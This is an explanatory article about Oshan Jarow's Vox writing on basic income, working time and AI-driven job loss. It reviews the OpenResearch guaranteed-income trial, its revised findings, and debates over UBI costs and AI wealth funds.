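# Oshan Jarow's writing for Vox on AI, automation and work

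## Who is Oshan Jarow, and what did he write about AI and work?

Oshan Jarow writes about economics and the study of consciousness. He worked for the US news site Vox from 2023 until 10 January 2025, the leaving date he gave on the social network Bluesky. He wrote for Future Perfect, Vox's section on important subjects that its editors think the press neglects. Only a few of his articles dealt with automation, cash payments and working hours. In those, he argued that governments should consider giving people cash because it relieves poverty, whether or not AI destroys jobs. He also argued that higher productivity gives workers more free time only when they have the power to claim it.

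Journalists use the terms "universal basic income" and "guaranteed income" loosely. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, such as $500 a month to every adult, with no work requirement or income test. A guaranteed income is also paid regularly, and recipients can spend it on anything and need do nothing to keep it, but it may be limited to people below a certain income. One example is the US trial that the research group OpenResearch ran from 2020 to 2023, largely with money from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The 1,000 people who received $1,000 a month had an average household income of $29,000, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Newspapers still called it a basic income study, as did Jarow in opening lines that appear in Prowly's *Oshan Jarow*, an entry in a database of journalists.

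Technological unemployment is job loss that occurs when machines or software take over work and new jobs do not make up for the loss. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that The New Republic described, want to automate the entire workforce within 30 years. If they succeeded and no new kinds of work appeared, this would be technological unemployment on the largest possible scale. Hardly anyone disputes that machines replace particular workers, but people disagree about whether the resulting unemployment lasts. According to an article that the World Economic Forum (2016) carried, technical progress can cause temporary unemployment but will not put people out of work for good. Ludden (2024) reported for the US radio network NPR, in *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid*, that many technology entrepreneurs fear lasting unemployment and have offered guaranteed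 income as a cushion against it.

### How economic life shapes the mind

Jarow came to the subject of cash payments differently. He has a degree in economics and philosophy, and his National Observer author page, *Oshan Jarow*, also mentions that he helped open a restaurant in New York's Hudson Valley. As a student he wanted to know how an economy affects what life feels like, but his department offered nothing on this. In *The Capitalist Production of Consciousness*, Jarow (2020) writes that he found the link in a bookshop in northern India, eleven months into a stay in Asia. Travellers had left behind more books on economics there than on anything except spirituality and meditation.

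That essay, which he put online on 1 May 2020 at the age of 26, contains most of the ideas he later expressed more plainly at Vox. He started from "set and setting", a phrase users of psychedelic drugs have for how a person's state of mind and surroundings shape a drug experience. Jarow applied it to ordinary waking life, arguing that people's normal state of mind also depends on their surroundings, and that the economy is a large part of those surroundings.

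The argument is roughly that an economy is the set of arrangements through which people meet their needs, starting with survival. The habits of attention and thought that help people survive within those arrangements come to seem normal. Where nearly everyone has to earn a wage to live, that need determines how people spend their days, which activities they are able to try, and so, in the long run, what sort of people they become.

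Jarow acknowledged that every economic system shapes minds, so he did not fault capitalism for doing so. He objected to what had happened since the 1970s, when deregulated markets combined with digital technology to form what he called "hyper-capitalism," a word he borrowed from the economist Thomas Piketty. He argued that companies under this system earn money from attention itself. They record what people do on their screens and use the data to improve machine-learning algorithms, so people can produce value for someone else even when they are off work. His early writing therefore treats AI as software that relies on people's attention, rather than as a cause of job losses.

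The modest version of Jarow's argument is hard to dispute, since a person who works long shifts and worries about rent has less time and attention for other things. But Jarow often claimed much more. In his newsletter *Mind Matters* (2020), where he summarised the essay for subscribers, he wrote that hyper-capitalism gives capital "full control" over the direction of human development. For the damage to mental health, he relied on the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who treats depression, attention deficit disorder and burnout as the typical illnesses of this century. Han's diagnosis is cultural, and Jarow cited no medical statistics to show that these illnesses rose because of digital markets, so the strong version of his claim remains a conjecture.

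Jarow drew on Henry George, an American political economist of the late nineteenth century, to move from diagnosis to remedy. George held that civilisation advances when there is both "association", meaning many people cooperating peacefully, and "equality", which Jarow read as equal access to the gains that earlier generations have made. Jarow thought modern economies have plenty of association but little equality. Most people can get the basic goods of modern life, but only by selling nearly all their time, so he saw the inequality as one of time as much as money.

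A UBI would, in his phrase, "decommodify" some of that time by giving everyone some hours they don't need to sell. For someone who earns $15 an hour, $500 a month is worth about 33 hours of work. That person could work less, or could keep the same hours and turn down the worst job on offer. Jarow expected people with this slack to experiment more with how they live. In the newsletter, he called basic income a "psychedelic policy" because it would change the setting in which minds develop.

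He also described the objections that people might simply idle, that a tax-funded income takes from those who earn and gives others something for nothing, and that cash might be a surrender to the market system instead of an alternative to it. He answered the first objection by arguing that we can learn little from how people spend their free time now, because so many of them are overworked and barely getting by. Someone who collapses in front of the television after a double shift might do something else with a free week. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about behaviour that the essay could not test. The OpenResearch trial, which began later that year, would provide some evidence.

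In a September 2020 guest essay for another writer's newsletter, *What does hyper-capitalism feel like?* (Jarow, 2020), he said that basic income alone could not create the free time he had in mind. The French philosopher André Gorz had proposed cutting working hours in stages while guaranteeing everyone an income. Jarow wanted less emphasis on hours set from above and more on each person's ability to choose. He proposed combining basic income with five other policies: progressive taxes on income and wealth, universal healthcare, "baby bonds" (public savings accounts for newborn children), "social dividends" (payments to citizens from collectively owned assets) and codetermination, which gives employees seats on company boards. Jarow thus already thought that free time depends on who holds power in the economy two years before Vox hired him.

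### The Future Perfect fellowship

In the meantime he hosted a podcast, *Musing Mind*, wrote the newsletter, and co-founded the Library of Economic Possibility. His profile on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new projects, describes the Library as a networked knowledge base on policies for a better economy. He said there that the interest behind all of this was how "the worlds we build structure the experiences we behold".

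Vox gave Jarow a year-long fellowship at Future Perfect in December 2022. Vox had launched the section in 2018 to cover the most critical issues of the day through the lens of effective altruism, according to Piper's *Future Perfect*. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Jarow announced the fellowship in a newsletter post, *How can we make this place more beautiful?*, where he also retold the section's origin story. The Vox writer Dylan Matthews, bored with a routine news item, asked his editor Ezra Klein why it mattered. Klein replied that if they wrote only about really important things, they would write about nothing but, say, malaria.

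Jarow was an unlikely recruit because he had never thought of himself as a journalist and worried that journalism would flatten his prose. He was encouraged by writers such as Barbara Ehrenreich, whose reporting on low-wage work he thought had probably done more for the working poor than most economists had. He also meant to keep what he called a healthy scepticism towards utilitarianism, which has strongly influenced effective altruists and holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

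In the same post, he hoped for affordable and beautiful housing, healthcare for every citizen and an end to factory farming. Two other hopes lead directly to his later articles on work. He wanted to remove economic insecurity from everyday life for everyone, whatever their income or education, and to give people more say over their own hours, instead of having the job market force "deadening forms of life" on them.

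As a first practical step, Jarow proposed restoring the expanded Child Tax Credit, a federal tax benefit for parents. In 2021 Congress had temporarily increased the credit and paid it even to parents with little or no income. After that expansion lapsed, families again needed earnings to receive the full amount. Jarow wanted the larger credit back without this work requirement, which he thought shut out the poorest families. Such a benefit is a form of unconditional cash, and the case for it doesn't depend on automation.

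### The articles on income and working time

By October 2023 Vox was describing him as a staff writer who covered "the frontiers of political economy and consciousness studies". He spent much of his time on the second subject. Prowly has a partial list of eleven of his Vox articles, which seems to come mostly from the second half of 2024. Seven are about meditation, drugs or the mind, and two are about economic policy. He also guest-hosted a Vox podcast for *Your mind needs chaos*, a conversation with a philosopher of neuroscience about the brain as a machine for making predictions.

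Three of Jarow's articles are the most relevant to automation, income and working time. In the earliest, *Why stop at the four-day workweek?* (10 October 2023), he argued that a shorter week remains a perk that employers can grant or withhold unless workers gain the bargaining power to decide how much of economic growth to take as time off. He discusses AI only briefly, as one of the developments that had revived an old hope of more leisure.

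Jarow's emphasis changed between the 2020 essay and the 2023 article. In the essay, he credited unions with winning the weekend and the 40-hour week, but objected that relying on them meant accepting a permanent conflict between workers and capital. He gave a sympathetic account of the philosopher Martin Hägglund's case for collective ownership instead. In the article, he put first unions and sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate pay and hours for a whole industry at once. He added guaranteed income, baby bonds and universal healthcare as support, because people who can meet their basic needs without a pay cheque are better able to refuse a bad job. This programme was more practical, and a reader could accept it without any theory of consciousness.

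The article that deals most directly with AI followed in July 2024, on the day OpenResearch published its results. Its headline, "Artificial intelligence isn't a good argument for basic income", states its thesis. According to the subheading, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial intelligence isn’t a good argument for basic income* (2024), cash has benefits that "have nothing to do with AI". Jarow wrote that supporters of basic income "might be better off severing ties with speculations about AI altogether", a passage quoted in The Week's *Big Tech's answer for AI-driven job loss*.

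In the third article he returned to the Child Tax Credit and asked whether the benefits of the expanded version fade. Prowly gives no date for the article, but its place in the list suggests late summer or autumn 2024. Jarow reported a new study that estimated the long-run benefits at nearly ten times the costs, and he presented a child allowance both as relief for poor children now and as an investment in the society they will join as adults. He defended cash on the same grounds as in the July article, this time for a policy the United States had already tried.

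In all three articles, Jarow wrote about who has enough money, who controls working time, and what governments could do about either. He did not discuss in them whether people can keep advanced AI systems under control. He wrote the articles before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, and when the July 2024 one appeared, ChatGPT had been public for about twenty months. Jarow could still ask what would become of Silicon Valley's support for basic income "if the AI bubble bursts", in a line quoted by The Week.

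## What did the OpenResearch cash study find, and how did Jarow read it?

Jarow spent much of his July 2024 article reporting on the OpenResearch study, whose first two papers, on employment and health, came out that day. A third, on spending and household finances, followed in August. The researchers issued new versions of the first two in January 2026, a year after Jarow had left Vox, and some of the numbers he reported have changed.

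### How the trial worked

Two non-profit organisations enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in nineteen counties of Texas and Illinois, including the Dallas and Chicago areas. Participants needed a 2019 household income below three times the federal poverty line, a limit Jarow gave as $77,250 for a family of four. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) explains that the organisers left out people who lived in subsidised housing or drew federal disability benefits, because the cash could have made them lose that support.

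Recruitment letters offered "$50 or more" a month, and everyone began on $50. A lottery then chose 1,000 of the 3,000 participants to receive $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, while the other 2,000 stayed on $50 as a control group. Because the choice was random, the researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the extra $950 a month. They collected data from surveys, time diaries on a phone app, blood samples and the earnings reports that employers send to state unemployment insurance agencies.

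The payments total $39.6 million, of which $36 million went to the winners. Jarow reported that OpenResearch had received $24 million from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and from OpenAI's nonprofit. The University of Toronto puts OpenAI's share of the transfers at $24 million. Jarow also disclosed that Vox Media had a partnership agreement with OpenAI and said its reporting remained editorially independent. There is little sign that the funding skewed the results in the funders' favor. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and much of what they later published disappointed supporters of basic income.

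### Jarow's figures and the later versions

The table compares the figures in Jarow's article with the researchers' later ones. Each figure is the difference between the people who received $1,000 and the control group.

| Outcome | Jarow, July 2024 | Later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $310 more a month | $310 (August 2024), $284 (January 2026) |
| Recipient's own income, without the transfer | $125 less a month | $150 less a month |
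| Employment | 2% lower | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Working time | 1.3 hours less a week | 1 to 2 hours less; still 1.3 in the surveys |
| Physical health | No gain | No gain |
| Stress and food security | Better in the first year only | Better in the first year only |

Jarow reported the first papers accurately, except that he gave the fall in employment as 2%. In the July 2024 version, Vivalt and colleagues put it at 2.0 percentage points. About 74% of the control group had a job according to the surveys, so a two-point drop is closer to 3%.

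The estimated fall in employment has since doubled to 4.1 points. Vivalt and colleagues find a fall of 2.3 points in the surveys and 6.6 points in the employers' reports, and they prefer this estimate because it combines the two. Neither source is complete, since the reports miss some contract and gig work and the surveys depend on what people choose to tell an interviewer. The researchers' estimate of lost income was $1,500 a year at first, about $2,000 in an intermediate version and $1,800 in the latest.

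Recipients "lost" income only relative to the control group, since most people in the trial were earning more by its end. Axios' *How extra cash changes lives* reports that recipients' incomes, excluding the grant, rose 52% over the three years, while the control group's rose 70%. Many participants had started from a low point during the pandemic.

Jarow also gave a figure only for the recipient's own income. Partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did, and Vivalt and colleagues now estimate that the payments lowered the whole household's other income by about $3,200 a year, or 28 cents for every dollar of extra cash. That is about $270 a month, more than twice the figure Jarow gave.

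*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) confirmed Jarow's spending figure of $310 and found that more than half of it went on food, rent and transport. The researchers then tried to trace the full $950. Spending accounted for 33 cents of each dollar and lower earnings for 22 cents, while savings rose slightly and debts rose by more. This left 47 cents unexplained. The researchers think most of that was spending that people didn't report, in which case $310 is too low.

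Bartik and colleagues found no lasting improvement in household finances. Recipients held a little more in the bank but owed more, partly on cars, and the best estimate is that their net worth fell by about $1,000, with a wide margin of error. They felt financially healthier at first, but not by the third year. The researchers suggest recipients may have felt less secure because they knew the payments were about to stop.

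The health results have barely changed. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, ruled out even very small average improvements in physical health. Recipients spent about $20 a month more on medical care and used hospitals and dentists more, which might help them later. Jarow reported this and accepted the researchers' advice that governments wanting better health should pay for healthcare directly. Sarah Miller's advice in Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024) was to "start with the policies that are actually about health."

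This result was especially awkward for Jarow. An earlier Vox article of his, excerpted by Giving Compass, covered research that linked a single year of poverty to 183,000 American deaths annually. Miller and colleagues cite a Vox article on poverty and mortality, apparently the same one, as an example of the argument that cash can improve health. Their trial counts against the hope that extra cash soon makes poor adults healthier, but it doesn't refute the link between poverty and mortality. The participants were 30 on average, an age at which few people are seriously ill, and three years may be too short to undo the harm of growing up poor.

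### Eight days off a year

Jarow converted the fall in working time into days. At 1.3 hours a week, it comes to about 68 hours over 52 weeks, or eight and a half working days. Over a month it is about five and a half hours, so recipients in effect gave up $125 in income for that time, or roughly $22 an hour. With the revised income figure, the rate is closer to $27.

Jarow doubted that the drop in work was a failure. He wrote that it was concentrated among young single parents, and asked whether eight more days off a year for them might count as a success. He added that Americans of all political persuasions used to expect economic growth to bring them more leisure. Vivalt and colleagues came close to agreeing with him, concluding that policymakers should remember that recipients showed by their choices that time away from work is "something they prize highly".

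An average of eight days can describe very different behaviour. Everyone might take a few extra days off, or three people in every hundred might give up a 40-hour job while the other 97 change nothing, and the average would be much the same. Vivalt and colleagues' latest results are closer to the second case. Most of the fall in work came from people leaving their main job, perhaps because few low-wage employers let staff reduce their hours. The average spell without work lasted 7.8 months in the control group and 0.8 months longer among recipients. For some of these people the time out may have been a relief, or a chance to study, but whether it was good for them depends on what came afterwards.

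The results by subgroup are too uncertain to show who these people were. In the 2026 version, the researchers highlight larger drops in work among people in their twenties and people without a bachelor's degree, but they label the comparisons exploratory. Income also fell more among people who had started above the poverty line. OpenResearch reports that spending rose most among those who started below twice that line. So the poorest recipients may have used more of the money to buy things, and less of it to cut back on work, than those who were slightly better off.

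Two other results complicate Jarow's reading. In the time diaries, leisure grew most, and the researchers could rule out even small average increases in time spent on childcare. So either few parents swapped shifts for time with their children, or other parents spent less time with theirs. The second result concerns job quality. In his 2020 essay, Jarow had expected people with a cash cushion to turn down the worst jobs. Recipients were more likely to look for a job but applied for fewer of them, and the researchers found no improvement across 35 measures of job quality. They could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Jarow's article left out the job findings, although they bear directly on his belief that cash gives workers more choice.

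There is also little evidence that the money made people value work less. An abstract on Miller's research page, *New Research*, reports some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important for individuals and for society.

### Glowing interviews and flat averages

OpenResearch also interviewed participants after the payments ended, and Jarow found these accounts far more positive than the statistics. A single mother in Chicago said her thinking had shifted, which let her start to plan. A man who had lost his job in the pandemic said the money gave him "peace of mind" to work out what he wanted from life. Jarow, who had argued since 2020 that economic conditions shape the mind, wrote that cash was "literally changing their minds for the better".

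Jarow acknowledged that this evidence was thin. OpenResearch had recorded only nine interviews, all with volunteers, and people with good stories may have been more likely to volunteer. He also recognized that the interviews conflicted with the surveys, in which the drop in stress had disappeared after a year.

Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed the study, told Jarow that opposite responses to the cash could cancel out in the average. One recipient might use the money to find better work and add ten hours a week, while another might cut ten hours to be with their children. Both may be better off, but their average change in hours is zero. In The 19th (2024), Rhodes compared asking whether cash is good to asking whether food is good, and preferred to ask what cash does in different places.

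This explanation works well for hours, where more can be right for one person and less for another, but badly for stress, which hardly anyone wants more of. If the cash had left most recipients calmer for three years, average stress would have fallen and stayed down. The same goes for life satisfaction, which Vivalt and colleagues found rose only in the first year. Jarow's suspicion about volunteers is a better explanation of that gap. People may also have got used to the money, or credited it in hindsight with changes that would have come anyway. OpenResearch has since publicly released three years of survey data, so other researchers can examine how widely individual results varied around the averages.

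### Lost work or a misread trial?

Jarow's article soon drew criticism. *On the UBI Paper*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, praised the study but dismissed his account of it as advocacy. It argued that he was already convinced basic income was good and tried to explain away the inconvenient results. It summed up his message as telling readers to ignore the numbers and listen to the anecdotes.

That is unfair to Jarow, who reported the disappointing numbers and warned readers about the anecdotes. But he was generous to end by counting the trial as a further addition to an "empirically sturdy" case for cash. It is harder to answer the essay's main complaint, that recipients got the equivalent of more than a year's household income and finished in much the same position as everyone else. Other economists, whom the researchers had asked to predict the results, expected better wages and more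 investment in education than the trial produced. Jarow's own section of Vox was later gloomier too, reporting in an article that first ran in the Future Perfect newsletter that the study "mostly" found no effects.

The free-market Pacific Research Institute's *Latest Experiment Further Proof That Basic Income Doesn't Lift People* went further, treating the longer unemployment and shorter hours as evidence that basic income fails. Advocates replied that the press had misread the trial. In *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, Gerena (2024) objected that reporters had fallen back on stereotypes of poor people as lazy. Jesús Gerena runs UpTogether, a non-profit that manages guaranteed income programmes, so he has a stake in the debate. He listed the trial's figures, including the bad ones, without disputing them, and argued that people who struggle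 to get by deserve time with their families as much as anyone.

In *Sam Altman's Basic Income Study*, UBI Works, another advocacy group, likened the loss of work to an extra 15-minute break each day. The arithmetic is right, since 1.3 hours a week spread over five days is just under 16 minutes a day. But like Jarow's eight days, the comparison doesn't describe what happened, because most of the loss came from people who had left their main job.

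UBI Works also credits the payments with lifting virtually everyone out of poverty, while the Pacific Research Institute denies in a headline that basic income does so. Much of this disagreement is about timing. Recipients had more money than the control group while the payments lasted, even though they earned less, but they had little lasting benefit once the payments stopped. The trial should disappoint someone who wants cash to work as an investment that pays for itself through better health and better jobs. It is fairly good news for someone who wants poor people to be less poor this year. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the lost work costs the government only about 4 cents in tax per dollar paid out.

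Landry (2024), writing for the Jain Family Institute, a research organisation, took a position between the two camps that fits these results better than either of theirs. He thought a broad guaranteed income was unlikely to recover much of its cost through economic gains, so its supporters still have to say who would pay for it. He found long-run returns more plausible for payments to families with children, though that case rests on earlier research.

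Jarow noted that the fall in work was "somewhat at odds" with other American trials, and it still is. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, found that employment rose by 0.8 percentage points on average across 30 randomised pilots. But only four of those pilots paid 500 people or more. OpenResearch's payments were larger and lasted longer than most, and its researchers could check what people told them against employers' records.

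### What a temporary payment cannot show

A person promised $1,000 a month for life can make plans that someone with three years of payments cannot. They might leave work for good or train for a career that takes five years to enter, so it is hard to say even in which direction the trial misleads. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that, on the usual economic assumptions, participants would have spread the money over their lives, saving about 90% of it and spending only about $95 more a month. They actually spent far more, much as if it were ordinary income. But they also knew when the payments would end, and they stepped up their search for work in the final year.

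The trial also covered only low-income adults under 41, and nobody in Texas or Illinois paid higher taxes to fund it. A national programme would tax some households to pay others, and those taxed might also change how much they work.

The 1,000 people who got the money were scattered over nineteen counties, so the study can't easily show what would happen if all their neighbours got it too. One better-off tenant in a building gave landlords no reason to raise rents. An employer who lost one warehouse worker could hire another at the same wage. If every worker in Dallas could afford to hold out for a better offer, employers might have to raise pay or improve shifts, and landlords might put up rents and take some of the gain.

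## Why did Jarow call AI a poor argument for basic income?

Sam Altman, who set the cash trial in motion, had warned for years that AI would eliminate jobs and make basic income necessary, and Elon Musk and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton agreed. In his article on the trial, Jarow argued that supporters of basic income should stop relying on that forecast. He reasoned that cash reduces poverty whatever happens to AI, while people who back basic income because they fear for their jobs may drop it if the job losses don't come. If the losses do come, the payments anyone seriously proposes are far too small to replace a wage.

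### Poverty with or without AI

Jarow wrote that the case for basic income would be just as strong if AI never advanced again. Poor people would still need money, and cash is a simple way to reach all of them, though it would require higher taxes. He expected basic income to "neither stave off dystopia nor usher in a leisurely paradise", only to leave fewer people poor. The OpenResearch trial fits this modest claim, since recipients had more money while the payments lasted.

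Jarow was not the first to make this point. Andrew Yang ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a promise of $1,000 a month for every adult, on the grounds that automation was about to cause mass unemployment. *Andrew Yang's ideas are better than you think*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, praised the policy but argued that Yang had given the wrong reason for it, and that the right reasons were less poverty, less risk and less hassle.

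*UBI Needs AGI to Make Sense*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes the opposite view. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at any mental task. The paper argues that because the United States already has Social Security, Medicaid, food aid and many other programmes, a universal payment makes sense only if AI radically transforms the economy. This is a fair challenge to Jarow, because it is easier to show that cash reduces poverty than to show that a UBI would do so better than the existing programmes, or than spending the same money on improving them. Jarow believed a UBI would work better than a "patchwork" of income-tested benefits, but his article did not compare the two.

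His argument from poverty also supports a guaranteed income for low earners at least as well as it supports a UBI. A government that only wants to reduce poverty has no obvious reason to send cheques to rich people. Scott Santens, a UBI campaigner, gives some reasons in *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI* (December 2025). Income tests involve paperwork that shuts out people who qualify, and they can penalise people for earning more. They also work badly for anyone whose income varies from month to month. These reasons don't depend on AI, so Jarow could have used them too.

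### If the job losses do not come

Jarow conceded that fear of AI draws far more attention to basic income than evidence does. Researchers had run many pilots without bringing the country any closer to a federal policy, whereas Yang had built a presidential campaign on automation. Jarow was therefore "conflicted" about whether supporters should welcome the attention and try to steer it towards poverty, or drop the link with AI. He preferred to drop the link, though he compared doing so to shouting into the void.

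Supporters of basic income can logically cite AI alongside other reasons for the policy. *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income*, from BIEN, the international network of basic income supporters, accepts that the best case for the policy never needed a prediction about vanishing jobs, and then treats AI as an additional reason. If the prediction fails, the other reasons remain. Jarow worried about the politics, because opponents can attack the most famous argument and ignore the rest.

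Musk now wants the federal government to pay a "universal high income", and Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes his prediction that work will be optional within 20 years, perhaps within ten. The libertarian magazine Reason replied in *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) that AI will not create a jobless dystopia but that paying people a lot not to work would. In a debate that Semafor published in April 2026, Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute saw little point in discussing a costly new benefit for "a labor-market apocalypse we haven't yet seen." Bourne could make that objection just by doubting the forecast, without having to show that cash fails poor people.

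Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, proposed an "AI Dividend" that avoided this problem. Payments would start automatically when economic indicators crossed set limits, funded by a tax on AI use and government stakes in the leading AI companies. Voters could support the plan without believing in mass unemployment, just as people insure a house without expecting a fire. But people who are poor now, Jarow's main concern, would get nothing until a crisis triggered the payments.

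Santens makes a different argument from AI, which is that everyone is owed a share of the proceeds because the technology rests on publicly funded research and on data from billions of people. His argument also depends on a forecast, that AI companies will make large profits, but it would hold even if AI put no one out of work. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, reports a related point from the futurist Martin Ford, that if wages stop giving consumers money to spend, businesses will need customers who get it some other way.

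The attention that Jarow predicted has come. Mureithi (2026) reports in *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, long wary of basic income, has acknowledged that it deserves serious consideration because of AI. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested that basic income could cushion the disruption. These remarks are still some way from a policy.

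### What AI has done to jobs so far

Jarow thought AI might flop, or become one more technology that "shifts things around for a bit". It has done neither. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out that AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the leading AI developers.

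Jarow's talk of an "AI bubble" conflated the share prices of AI companies with the technology's effect on jobs. Share prices can collapse because investors paid too much, even while the models keep improving and employers keep buying them. A crash or boom in those prices therefore doesn't prove whether jobs are safe.

Progress in AI also doesn't show how many people will lose their jobs. Bourne cited early research by Anthropic that found no rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but slower hiring of younger workers. Unemployment across the United States was 4.3% at the time. The slower hiring matters because unemployment figures for an occupation can miss people who never got into it, such as a graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer.

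By contrast, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, reportedly counted 87,000 US job cuts attributed directly to AI between January and May 2026. *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026) takes this figure from a magazine article. It amounts to about 17,000 cuts a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because they may leave posts empty without announcing it. It also leaves out any jobs that AI creates.

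Forecasts vary partly because they measure different things. Andrea Nahles, who heads Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and perhaps a similar number to appear, though not necessarily jobs that the same people can do. Santens puts the likely disruption at 10% to 25% of the labour market. His sources include a World Economic Forum report that forecasts disruption to 22% of jobs by 2030, and an MIT index that finds an overlap between what current AI systems can do and work worth 11.7% of US wages. That overlap is not a forecast of unemployment, because if software can do a tenth of everyone's work, an employer might cut one job in ten, or keep all ten and produce more.

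Up to the spring of 2026, AI improved very quickly and US unemployment stayed low. Jarow had expected the job-loss argument for basic income to weaken if AI stalled, but it can also weaken while AI improves quickly, as long as most people still have work. The slow hiring of young people makes this conclusion less certain, since employers may stop recruiting well before they dismiss staff.

### Half a living wage

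Even if AI eliminates jobs as forecast, a basic income could leave families well short of a living wage. Jarow considered a family of four in which each member, including the children, received the $1,000 a month paid in the OpenResearch trial, for a total of $48,000 a year. The Living Wage Calculator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put the average living wage for such a family at about $104,000, so the payments would cover 46% of it and leave the family $56,000 short.

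Jarow was being generous, because most proposals don't pay children the full amount. If only the two adults get the money, the family gets $24,000, or 23% of a living wage. For the family to reach $104,000 without any earnings, each adult would need $52,000 a year, more than four times what the trial paid.

The journalist Eduardo Porter made the same objection in the Guardian, in *Why universal basic income still can't meet the challenges*. He calculated that two parents and two children living on Yang's payments would fall 25% short of the poverty line, which implies a line of about $32,000. Jarow's $48,000 is well above that, so a payment can lift a family out of poverty and still be much too small to replace its wages. Porter concluded that UBI was the wrong policy, while Jarow objected to the reason people gave for supporting it.

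Santens answers that no serious supporter offers UBI as a replacement for everyone's pay. He wants it to be a floor that people add their earnings to, and he expects AI to lower wages and make people change jobs often while most go on working. This is a better reply to Jarow than to Porter, because Jarow's calculation deals with the extreme case in which "we really do all lose our jobs". If one parent loses a job and the other keeps working, $24,000 a year could well save the family's home. Jarow didn't consider in his article that cash could cushion a partial loss of wages, even though it can't replace wages across a whole economy.

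Another possible solution is Altman's prediction that AI will make everything cheaper. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) invited readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years. Prices would have to fall by 54% for $48,000 to buy what $104,000 buys today, which would take a little over two years at that rate. But Altman also noted that housing, healthcare and higher education, which are large parts of a family's budget, had been getting more expensive. The economist William Gale raised this problem in a seminar with him, transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). A haircut takes as long as it did 300 years ago, and there may be less room for the sort of gains that made computers cheap in services that depend on human contact.

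### What a UBI would cost

Critics usually quote the gross cost, which is the payment multiplied by the number of recipients. Bourne calculated that giving every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget. That figure implies about 308 million recipients, somewhat fewer than the US population. Porter calculated that paying every adult $53,000, roughly what the median worker earns, would cost over $14 trillion, or about 45% of GDP.

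Supporters prefer the net cost, which leaves out money that people receive and then pay back in tax. Suppose every adult receives $16,000 and pays an extra 50 cents in tax on each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings keeps all $16,000. Someone who earns $20,000 pays back $10,000 and is $6,000 better off, and someone who earns $32,000 pays back the full $16,000. The gross cost for these three people is $48,000, but the net cost is $22,000, which better-paid taxpayers have to cover.

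Santens cites a working paper by Karl Widerquist and Jack Rossbach that applies this reasoning to the whole country, using 2024 data. They estimate that paying $16,000 to each adult and $8,000 to each child would have a net cost of between $606 billion and $649 billion a year, a little over 2% of GDP. The gross cost of the adults' payments alone would be about $4.2 trillion. A family of two adults and two children would receive $48,000, the same sum as in Jarow's example.

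Net cost is the better guide to what richer households would have to give up, but it doesn't capture the effect on work. A worker who earns less than $32,000 would keep at most half of each extra dollar, and some might decide to work less. In *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, an article for the conservative National Review, Corinth and Joshua Bandoch (2026) also warn of higher prices and say they would rather spend on training and apprenticeships.

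Another weakness of the low estimate supports Jarow. The estimate depends on most people having jobs and being able to pay the money back. If AI put half of them out of work, more people would keep the full payment and fewer would be left to fund it. If nobody earned a wage, the net cost would equal the gross cost. A UBI costing 2% of GDP is therefore a plausible policy against poverty in an economy much like today's, but supporters can't assume it would cost the same in a world without work. Governments there would have to tax companies, land or wealth, as Santens himself proposes.

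### Wealth funds and guaranteed jobs

Jarow thought that separating basic income from automation would make people ask what would help if AI did cause mass unemployment. His own suggestions were brief. He mentioned a job guarantee and wondered whether a more democratic economy might free people from having to work and share out any remaining work. He wrote most about the social wealth fund that Altman had described in 2021.

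Each year, Altman's American Equity Fund would take 2.5% of the value of large companies, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of privately held land, in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive an equal portion of both. Altman started from $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double in a decade, and subtracted 15% because the tax would depress prices. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, close to Altman's figure of $13,500.

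The payment is that large because the fund would pay out everything it collected. OpenAI later proposed a Public Wealth Fund, which seems to work differently. According to the plan, as quoted by Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would hold long-term investments and could distribute the returns. If a government kept Altman's $3.4 trillion and paid out a 4% return, each adult would get about $540 a year. OpenAI has not said how big its fund would be or who would pay into it, and in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) it called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

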